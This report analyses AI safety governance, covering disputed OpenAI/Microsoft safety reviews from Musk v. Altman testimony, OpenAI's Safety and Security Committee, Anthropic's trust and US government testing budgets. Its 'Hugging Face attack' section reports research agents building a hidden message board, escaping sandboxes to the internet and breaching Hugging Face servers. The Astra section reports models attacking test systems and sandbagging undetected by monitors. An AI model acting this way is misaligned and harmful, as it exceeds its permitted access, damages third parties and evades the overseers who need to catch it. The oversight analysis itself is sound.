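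Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety researcher who appeared as a witness for Musk, thought the model in India posed little risk but the precedent mattered. Her view is reasonable, because people at a company learn from cases like this whether reviews are compulsory. If nothing happens to a team that skips the review for a harmless model, the next team will be more inclined to trust its own judgment that its model is harmless.

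thezvi thinks the test did have a lasting effect, because it put "Sydney", the erratic persona of Bing's early chatbot, into the text on which companies trained later models. That is hard to verify, and the chatbot's much larger public launch in 2023 would probably have done the same without any test in India.

### The GPT-4 features

The second dispute is about what Altman told OpenAI's directors. In late 2022, he allegedly said that a safety panel had approved features in the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved, according to a social media thread by Farrow quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

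The evidence for this episode is weaker than the evidence for the India test. It comes from the New Yorker's reporting, and no one is known to have testified to it under oath. IBTimes UK added the qualifier "if accurate". The documents Toner received would show whether the account is accurate, but they are not public.

Altman could also have said this without lying. If the safety panel had approved the model, he might have assumed that its features were covered, or he might have repeated what a colleague told him. Either way, the directors were wrong about what reviewers had approved, and they would have stayed wrong if Toner had not asked for the papers. The discrepancy was apparently easy to see once she had them, so OpenAI could have avoided the problem by routinely sending the directors the approvals.

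A similar ambiguity arose in a later exchange. According to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, Altman told staff in 2024 that safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan to raise trillions of dollars for computer chips. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment research team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Altman, urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved it. A written decision would make clear whether a safety team had approved a plan or only been consulted.

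Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the company's board of directors had also "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). It is not clear whether the DSB reviewed ChatGPT. Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children.

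### GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in late 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman had incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The jury in Musk's lawsuit watched a recording of her deposition on 6 May 2026. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and the board as the DSB.

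The same claim had played a part in Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive whom the memo apparently called the company's general counsel.

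OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about this section on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, adding that he had thought he did at the time. He did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

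The memo adds no independent evidence to Murati's testimony on this point, because she was the source of both. She knows first-hand what Altman told her, but it is harder to establish what the lawyers had told him. Kwon is the obvious person to ask, and the independent directors could have asked him in 2023, when they received the memo while considering whether to dismiss Altman. Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

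Whether GPT-4 Turbo actually skipped the review is a separate question. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, said it did. David Schizer, the expert witness who condemned such conduct, was assuming Molo's facts were right and had no knowledge of them himself. If Murati discovered the discrepancy in time, she could have sent the model to the DSB anyway. If she did, the episode was an attempt to avoid a review that failed because one executive checked what she had heard.

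Murati is a fairly credible witness. She testified under penalty of perjury, and although she said that Altman had at times deceived her, she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. According to Khaleej Times, she pressed the directors in 2023 to justify his removal more fully because she feared the company would fall apart. This makes it less likely that she made up an accusation to get rid of him. But by the time of the trial she was running her own AI company, so she had something to gain if OpenAI lost.

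McCauley's deposition, which the jury saw the next day, was mostly about trust. She said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed. The Mendocino Voice reported that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, and were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. These concerns explain why the directors took Murati's account seriously. The deposition is weaker evidence of what Kwon said about GPT-4 Turbo, since a director would have heard about that secondhand.

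### The evidence from Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed OpenAI's non-profit mission. His lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The lawyers had every reason to look for the passages that made Altman look worst. The jury hearing too little of such testimony is probably a greater danger than witnesses inventing things. For example, Sutskever's memo looks damning until one reads his deposition answers to OpenAI's own lawyer.

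Many of the New Yorker's sources are anonymous, so readers cannot judge their motives. The article also relies on memos by people who had fallen out with Altman, including Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In a passage that thezvi quotes, they acknowledged that the memos contained no "smoking gun". thezvi considered the article mostly fair, though written to make things look suspicious.

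Altman testified on 12 May. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse record him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and expressing regret for "misunderstandings". He accepted that trust had broken down between him and the directors, but disputed Molo's description of what the other witnesses had said. These general denials leave open whether he told Murati that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, and why he did not mention India.

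OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Kolter testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety, and that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit first. But he joined the board of directors in August 2024, so his experience did not cover 2022 and 2023, when all three episodes took place.

The trial was a poor source of information about Microsoft's half of the DSB. Lopatto joked that whenever one of Microsoft's lawyers questioned a witness, it was to ask, "And Microsoft wasn't there?" Kevin Scott, who by Microsoft's account co-chaired the council that settled its difficult AI questions, testified on 13 May. KTVU's summary of his testimony covered Microsoft's early dealings with OpenAI and its investment, but not the India test.

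On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI. According to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), the jurors decided that Musk had waited too long to file his claims for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, and neither the jury nor the judge made a finding about the DSB. They might well have made none even if he had sued in time, because his claims were about what the company had done with a charity's money and purpose. The verdict therefore gives no reason to trust the testimony more or less.

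### Who decides what counts as a release

If the accounts are right, the people who wanted to release a product also decided whether the safety board would review it, or reported what the board had decided. Microsoft wanted to try GPT-4 in Bing and treated a trial on real users as something it could do without the board. Altman was responsible for OpenAI's products and also told the directors and Murati what the reviewers and lawyers had said.

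A release can miss review without anyone acting in bad faith. Engineers running a small trial naturally think of it as preparation for a release, since they want to learn from it before committing to one. A manager with a cheaper version of an old model can reasonably think the board has already reviewed it. When a partner launches the product, each company may assume the other has checked it.

Small trials are also a safety measure, which makes the problem harder. Microsoft listed an "incremental release strategy" among the ways it reduced the risks of Bing's chatbot, because releasing it to a few people first let the company fix problems before many more could use it. This is sensible, but the first users are still members of the public, and a trial cannot replace the review that should come before it.

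All three problems were discovered because someone spoke up or asked a question. An employee approached McCauley after a meeting, Toner requested documents, and Murati compared what Altman had told her with what the lawyers thought. A company cannot count on that happening every time, and other problems may have gone unnoticed because nobody asked.

OpenAI's 2025 framework seems better on this point than the 2023 capability thresholds, because it also covers significant changes to existing models. But the Safety Advisory Group can settle a doubtful case only if someone brings it to the group, and its members have no obvious authority over engineers at Microsoft.

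### A trigger rule for all three cases

A better rule would ignore what the product team calls a launch, and ask who will be able to use the model and what has changed since the last approval. It might have four parts:

1. The board must give its approval before anyone outside the two companies uses a model or receives its answers. The approval covers only a particular version, with particular features, for a particular group of users. It makes no difference how many users there are, how long a trial lasts, or whether the launch is a partner's.
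2. A registrar, who works for the board and has no role in the product, decides whether an existing approval covers a launch. A lawyer who believes that a launch needs no review must write to the registrar directly.
3. The registrar sends each decision to the directors of both companies at the same time as to the product team, with a list of what the board approved and what it did not.
4. Engineers at either company must enter the approval's reference number before they can turn the model on for outside users.

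Since its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has also had reason to worry about internal use. A company in that position could extend the first part to its own employees.

The table applies the rule to the three episodes. Neither company has published how long a DSB review took, so the delays are assumed to be 20 working days for a full review and five for a short one. Twenty working days is close to the 30 days that the presidential order of June 2026 set aside for federal review. Five is enough to repeat the standard tests and compare the results with those of the approved version.

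| Episode | Why the rule applies | What would have been different | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| India test, 2022 | Members of the public used an unapproved model | Bing's engineers would have had no reference number to enter | 20 working days |
| GPT-4 features, late 2022 | The approval did not cover the features | The directors would have had the list without asking for it | 5 working days |
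| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | It was a new version of an approved model | The registrar would have heard from the lawyers themselves | 5 working days |

The total is 30 working days, or six weeks, spread over roughly a year. It would be less if the board reviewed the features together with GPT-4. Six weeks is a significant delay for a company racing its competitors, but most of it comes from the India test, where Microsoft was using a model months before its public release and could most easily have waited.

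The rule would also apply to many harmless launches. Suppose that in one year the companies release four new models and 12 new versions or features, and run 40 small trials of models that the board has already approved. If the registrar can clear a small trial in a day, the delay would be 20 working days for each new model, five for each version or feature, and one for each trial. The total would be 180 days across 56 launches, or an average of just over three days each. If every launch needed a full review, the total would be 1,120 days. Teams would then have a strong reason to skip small trials and go straight to large releases, which would be more dangerous.

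A busy registrar doing quick reviews may start approving everything. One safeguard is to set a margin in advance and require a full review of any new version that outscores the approved one by more than that margin on tests of dangerous abilities. Urgent repairs need an exception, because a team that has found a way to stop a model from giving out dangerous instructions should not have to wait five days to use it. The exception should cover only changes that restrict what the model does, and the registrar should check them within a day or two afterwards. Otherwise, teams will soon describe ordinary updates as repairs.

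The reference number is probably the hardest part to agree on, because it would let a joint board hold up Microsoft's own search engine. KTVU reported Altman's testimony that if OpenAI decides for safety reasons not to commercialise some of its research, "Microsoft doesn't get that either". But he was answering a question about artificial general intelligence, and in 2022 Microsoft already had an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI would have had to make the lock a condition of handing over the model, which is a lot to ask of a partner about to invest $10 billion, as Microsoft did in 2023. Without the lock, though, the registrar could only have told Microsoft not to run the test, and OpenAI had reportedly tried that already.

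## Giving a committee the power to stop a release: OpenAI and Anthropic

Advisers can only ask a company to wait, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both given legal power over management to people who do not run the company. A committee of OpenAI's directors can halt a release, and a trust can appoint most of Anthropic's directors. The chair of OpenAI's committee says it has formally asked for a delay at least twice. But OpenAI's most serious accident, in July 2026, involved a model that the company never planned to release, and no public record shows that anyone told the committee about the warning signs.

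### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with them, and took him back four days later under pressure from staff and investors. Stokel-Walker writes that people still dispute exactly what happened in the boardroom, but a later review attributed the firing to lost trust, not safety concerns.

That finding limits what the episode shows about safety vetoes. The directors were not trying to stop a particular model, and employees who would revolt over losing their chief executive might well accept a month's delay to a product. But the episode did show that firing the chief executive is a poor way to enforce safety. A power to delay a single release is much easier to use, because directors will hesitate to fire a chief executive over one doubtful model, and they may lose their own seats if they try and fail.

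OpenAI gave its board that power within a month. Guidelines published on 18 December 2023 let the directors hold back a model even if management had judged it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). The guidelines did not solve the problem of directors having too little time or information to use that power.

### The Safety and Security Committee

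OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. Sutskever and Leike had left the company earlier that month. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

The first members were Altman and three other directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI (2024) gave the committee 90 days to produce its first recommendations, which the full board could accept or reject. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter joined in August, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

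After its 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become independent. Altman and Taylor left the committee in September, and Kolter took over as chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that it could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

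### The agreement with two attorneys general

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, to raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because a charity controlled the business. They agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments, most of them in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the SSC became a committee of the foundation.

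Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

OpenAI had now made the promise to someone outside the company. The foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The duty to give notice suggests that the foundation could still weaken the committee, but not in secret. The committee has far more protection than Google's 2019 council, which Google could close by posting a note on a website.

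The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. This gives a director legal grounds to vote for an expensive delay even if investors object.

The committee's power depends largely on which decisions count as "safety and security". OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase or published the contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

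### How a release decision is made

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) still makes a recommendation on each new model, and Altman or his delegate still decides. The SSC then reviews the model and can ask for more evidence, request a delay, require further safeguards or halt the release.

It is unclear whether a model can be released if the committee does nothing. An "effective approval right" suggests that the model has to wait until the committee agrees. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, written before the restructuring, instead allows the board to reverse the chief executive's decision, which implies that the decision stands unless the board acts. The difference is important because the committee's directors are part-time. If they are short of time or information, the model is held up under the first reading and released under the second.

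The SAG's role may also lack legal backing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. California can fine the company up to $1 million for each violation of it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers at two advocacy groups, found that this rulebook leaves out the SAG's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If that is right, bypassing the SAG would break OpenAI's voluntary policy but not the rulebook that California can enforce.

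The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from the Musk trial. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Lopatto and Field also reported the formal delays in their coverage of the trial for The Verge.

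Kolter was a witness for OpenAI, but he was testifying under oath about events that could be checked against the company's records. His account is therefore fairly strong evidence that the committee has some real power. It is weaker evidence of how the committee would fare in a serious dispute. He did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and management may have agreed because waiting did the company little harm. A better test would be an attempt to delay a launch that the company had already announced, when a competitor was about to release something similar.

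### What the committee is told

Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything management regularly sends the board, and anything else it sends the board about safety. But if management does not tell the directors about an incident, Kolter is not entitled to hear about it either.

The committee's other members depend on management for information too. When the committee became independent in 2024, company leaders were to brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, according to Peters. OpenAI's earlier directors had also received briefings, including the long one in which Altman did not mention Microsoft's test in India.

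A committee with its own staff could check what the company tells it. Under the memorandum, the company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, which gives the foundation a stronger claim on the company's resources than most reviewers have.

There is little sign that the foundation has used this right for safety oversight. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the committee full-time. The foundation's first full-time hires, announced in March 2026, work on grants and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to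 play down the committee, but his answer is consistent with the lack of visible staff.

DeepMind Health gave its reviewers £50,000 a year, and they used it to hire a security firm and their own lawyers. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so the committee could afford to do the same. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the two groups behind Not For Private Gain, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

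### Kolter, Christiano and the overlapping boards

In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors. All except Kolter, including the committee's other three members, also sat on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards know the company's plans and can raise the committee's concerns with management, but they are also responsible for the business whose products they might have to delay. One of these directors, D'Angelo, is chief executive of Quora, whose Poe chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer, so holding back a model could affect his company.

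Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee that month. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and worked on testing frontier models at CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the foundation and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation said he would only be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remained an adviser at CAISI, where he agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

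His appointment gives the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge of AI safety. If the other members have stayed the same, two of the five now have no vote on the company's board. The three with a board vote could still outvote the other two, assuming the committee decides by majority.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to seat at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. Christiano's appointment brings the number to two. But California's memorandum calls for at least one "current" director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. California may accept any second director who serves only on the foundation's board,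 which is how Not For Private Gain understood the requirement.

### The Hugging Face attack

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Each model ran as many separate agents, copies that use software tools to carry out a task. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep most of them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI let them install software packages through Artifactory, a service that stores them.

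On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. The agents gradually turned the service into a message board, and by 26 May one of them had used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

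The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down on 4 July. Security staff removed exposed credentials, closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The company then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

The test behind the attack was ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. From 11 July they exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

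Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found unusual activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the attack a day later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not been running its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. The company calculated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

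The committee's power to halt a release was of little use here, because nobody was proposing a release. Its written remit also covers model development, so it could have demanded safer tests. But no public record shows that anyone told it about the message board or the unauthorised internet access, or that it approved restarting the tests in July. By OpenAI's account, even the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what another team had seen in May. The committee's part-time directors are therefore unlikely to have known about it.

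The committee first appears in the public record on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee would oversee the company's review of the attack. A spokesperson repeated this three days later in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The role was awkward because the committee's own performance was one of the things worth investigating. OpenAI's August account of the attack does not mention the committee. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and noted that the company had redacted many important details from its technical report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

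A rule about reporting incidents might have helped more than the veto. If OpenAI had been required to tell the committee within two days of anyone noticing that a model had gone online without permission, the members would have known by about the start of June, nearly six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the rule had applied only to formal security incidents, they would have heard on 7 July, four days before it. They might still have let the tests restart, as the staff did, but they could have asked whether the monitors were on.

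OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must report a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Whoever is on duty has to make that decision, since no committee can meet that fast. Restarting is less urgent, so requiring the committee's approval after a serious incident would make sense.

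### The training pauses and GPT-6 Astra

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, until 28 August. Meanwhile, it was preparing GPT-6 Astra, a separate model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI began releasing the model to customers two days later.

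Astra was the first model rated Critical, and the reviewers had no settled standard to apply. OpenAI had said it would update its framework before any model became Critical, because the existing version did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without making that update, and accused the company of improvising. The improvised measures were substantial and included encrypting copies of the model and monitoring all internal use that involved tools. Still, a company that decides what is safe enough while preparing a launch will be tempted to choose a standard it can meet in time.

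The evidence on Astra left room for disagreement. In a simulation based on ExploitGym's hardest tasks, the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning, and when testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

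One reviewer might approve the release because the model behaved better, while another might ask for more time because monitoring, the backup for when a model misbehaves, had become less reliable. OpenAI published the evidence for both views, but not what the SAG recommended or whether the SSC discussed it.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The committee exists to make this kind of decision, but no public record shows that it made this one.

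| Decision in 2026 | Who made it, on the public record | Recorded part of the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting cyber tests, early July | OpenAI; no named person | None |
| Investigating the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, with outside advisers | Oversight |
| Pausing some training for two weeks | OpenAI; no named person | None |
| Restarting the largest run, 28 August | OpenAI; no named person | None |
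| Rating Astra Critical, 1 September | OpenAI; research vice-president Amelia Glaese briefed reporters | None |
| Releasing Astra, 3 September | OpenAI; under its rules, Altman or his delegate | None |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI; no named person | None |

The right-hand column does not prove that the committee did nothing, because its two formal delays were also missing from the public record until Kolter testified about them in a lawsuit. The committee could have demanded every pause in the table, or heard about them afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the pauses are little evidence of whether the committee works. OpenAI could easily fix this by publishing, after a few months, how many times the committee had met, what it had asked for and whether the company had complied. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include much of this in its first annual report on its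 mission, due around the end of October 2026.

### Shorter tests and a reactive safety culture

A committee can judge a model only as well as the company has tested it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its testers only a few days to check new models, much less time than before. Storyboard18, summarising the report, said that it drew on eight sources and that the testing had also become less thorough. OpenAI replied in the Financial Times article that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, though Storyboard18 wrote that the company had not publicly responded.

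Both accounts could be accurate. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but a specialist may need weeks to find a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for. Kolter's testimony is somewhat reassuring, because he said the committee had delayed models by asking for more data. The committee could also set a minimum testing period, so the product team would know from the start how long to allow.

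David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, made a broader criticism in an essay for The Atlantic after leaving the company in 2026. He argued that OpenAI practically guarantees failures by fixing safety problems only after they emerge. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where engineers build in enough backups that one mistake does not become a disaster.

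OpenAI's usual defence is "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. This is reasonable when mistakes are small and the company can correct them. Robinson argues that losing control of a very capable model may be neither small nor correctable. OpenAI's account of July partly supports him, since the company conceded that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". But it also delayed parts of Astra's development before that model had caused any known harm.

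### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees, works less directly, by choosing four of the company's seven directors, a majority of the board. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

If the founders wanted to release a model that the trust's four directors thought was dangerous, and the decision came before the board, the four would win by four votes to three. Shareholders could not replace them. But OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders in 2023 either, and they still lost. Anthropic's structure would not stop employees from threatening to leave or major customers from complaining.

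The board also might not vote on the release at all. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board. If the directors never heard about the model, or heard and did nothing, the trustees could replace them, but Anthropic would probably have released the model by then. Over several years the trust can shape who makes decisions, but it is too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

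Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first ones, which he thought could either protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The structure is at least hard to change, because that requires substantial agreement among several parties.

Anthropic has been more willing to change its safety policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect in February 2026, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). When several companies have models of similar ability, none has such a lead, so the remaining commitment may rarely apply.

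One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little for public safety if the others carry on. Another is that a pledge a company would not keep is worse than none. But the change also made the directors' job harder. A director who wanted to pause could once have said that the company's own policy required it, but now might first have to show that Anthropic was far enough ahead. OpenAI's policy has a similar weakness, since it allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

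### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers rely more on their own managers. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils, which is consistent with Hassabis's description to staff in 2021 of a board made up mostly of senior Google executives. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves release decisions to senior leaders, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns responsibility for particular risks to individual employees. None of the three is known to have a committee of independent directors that can halt a release, or a trust like Anthropic's.

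## Paying for and hiring government testers

When a company's own managers decide whether to release a model, a government tester may be one of the few outsiders to examine it before customers use it. In the United States, CAISI does this testing. The centre has perhaps 20 to 30 full-time employees, and Congress has given it $10 million a year. Proposals for a larger budget range from $20 million to $155 million a year.

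### What testing a model requires

Most of the cost of testing is staff. Machine-learning engineers build and run the tests, and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has estimated what CAISI's work would cost, explains why testing takes so much labour. A model's performance depends partly on its "scaffolding", the software and tools around it, so testers have to try many set-ups to find the limit of what it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, because a model may pass a test by brute force or fail one because a question was faulty.

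IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, by 1.8, roughly the ratio of internal running costs to salaries at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, plus 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% for computing. On these assumptions, a team of ten would cost about $4.5 million a year, including about $310,000 for computing. IFP uses the same salary for everyone, which it acknowledges understates the cost of senior specialists.

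IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with departments such as Energy and Homeland Security. Their expertise would reduce the number of specialists CAISI has to hire.

IFP also expects the engineering work to shrink once CAISI has built its tests, which IFP thinks can "run for many years before needing major updates". That seems optimistic, because a test is of little use once every new model passes it, and *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's agenda, observes that a new best model appears every month.

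Secure computers are the most expensive thing to set up. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and foreign governments would want to steal any copy the testers held. A 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes an isolated facility that could withstand such theft attempts. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The memo estimates that setting up an enlarged centre with secure computers would cost $155–275 million, on top of its annual budget.

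Even 128 chips would be a lot for a classified government network. Mahmood reports that US Central Command acquired 28 in 2025, and that its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on such a network. Borrowing secure computers from the Energy Department's laboratories would be cheaper, and the Federation suggests this as a first step. It warns that CAISI could not safely hold model weights without a secure facility, which would severely limit its testing. But CAISI has already completed dozens of evaluations, apparently without such a facility, so it can do a great deal of testing in the meantime.

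### The US centre's budget and staff

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and directed it towards national security and foreign AI. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended that September. The centre had received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ reported that for 2026 Congress set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research but only a maximum for the centre, so NIST could have given it less.

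The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects at federal agencies. The loan was spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years and brought the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. The centre may have to repay much of the loan. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), the fund has required borrowers to repay at least half of new investments since February 2024, and has given priority to full repayment since May 2025. Congress gave the fund only $5 million of new money for 2026, so another $10 million loan might be hard to get.

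Mahmood's figure of 20 to 30 employees is an estimate, but it fits the budget. At IFP's rates, $10 million would pay for about 22 technical staff, including their contracts and computing, and $15 million for about 33. Mahmood also lists 15 tasks that the White House gave CAISI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, ranging from testing Chinese models for bias to helping intelligence agencies write standards. With 30 employees, CAISI would have two people per task if none of them were managers or worked on the other duties Lutnick had assigned.

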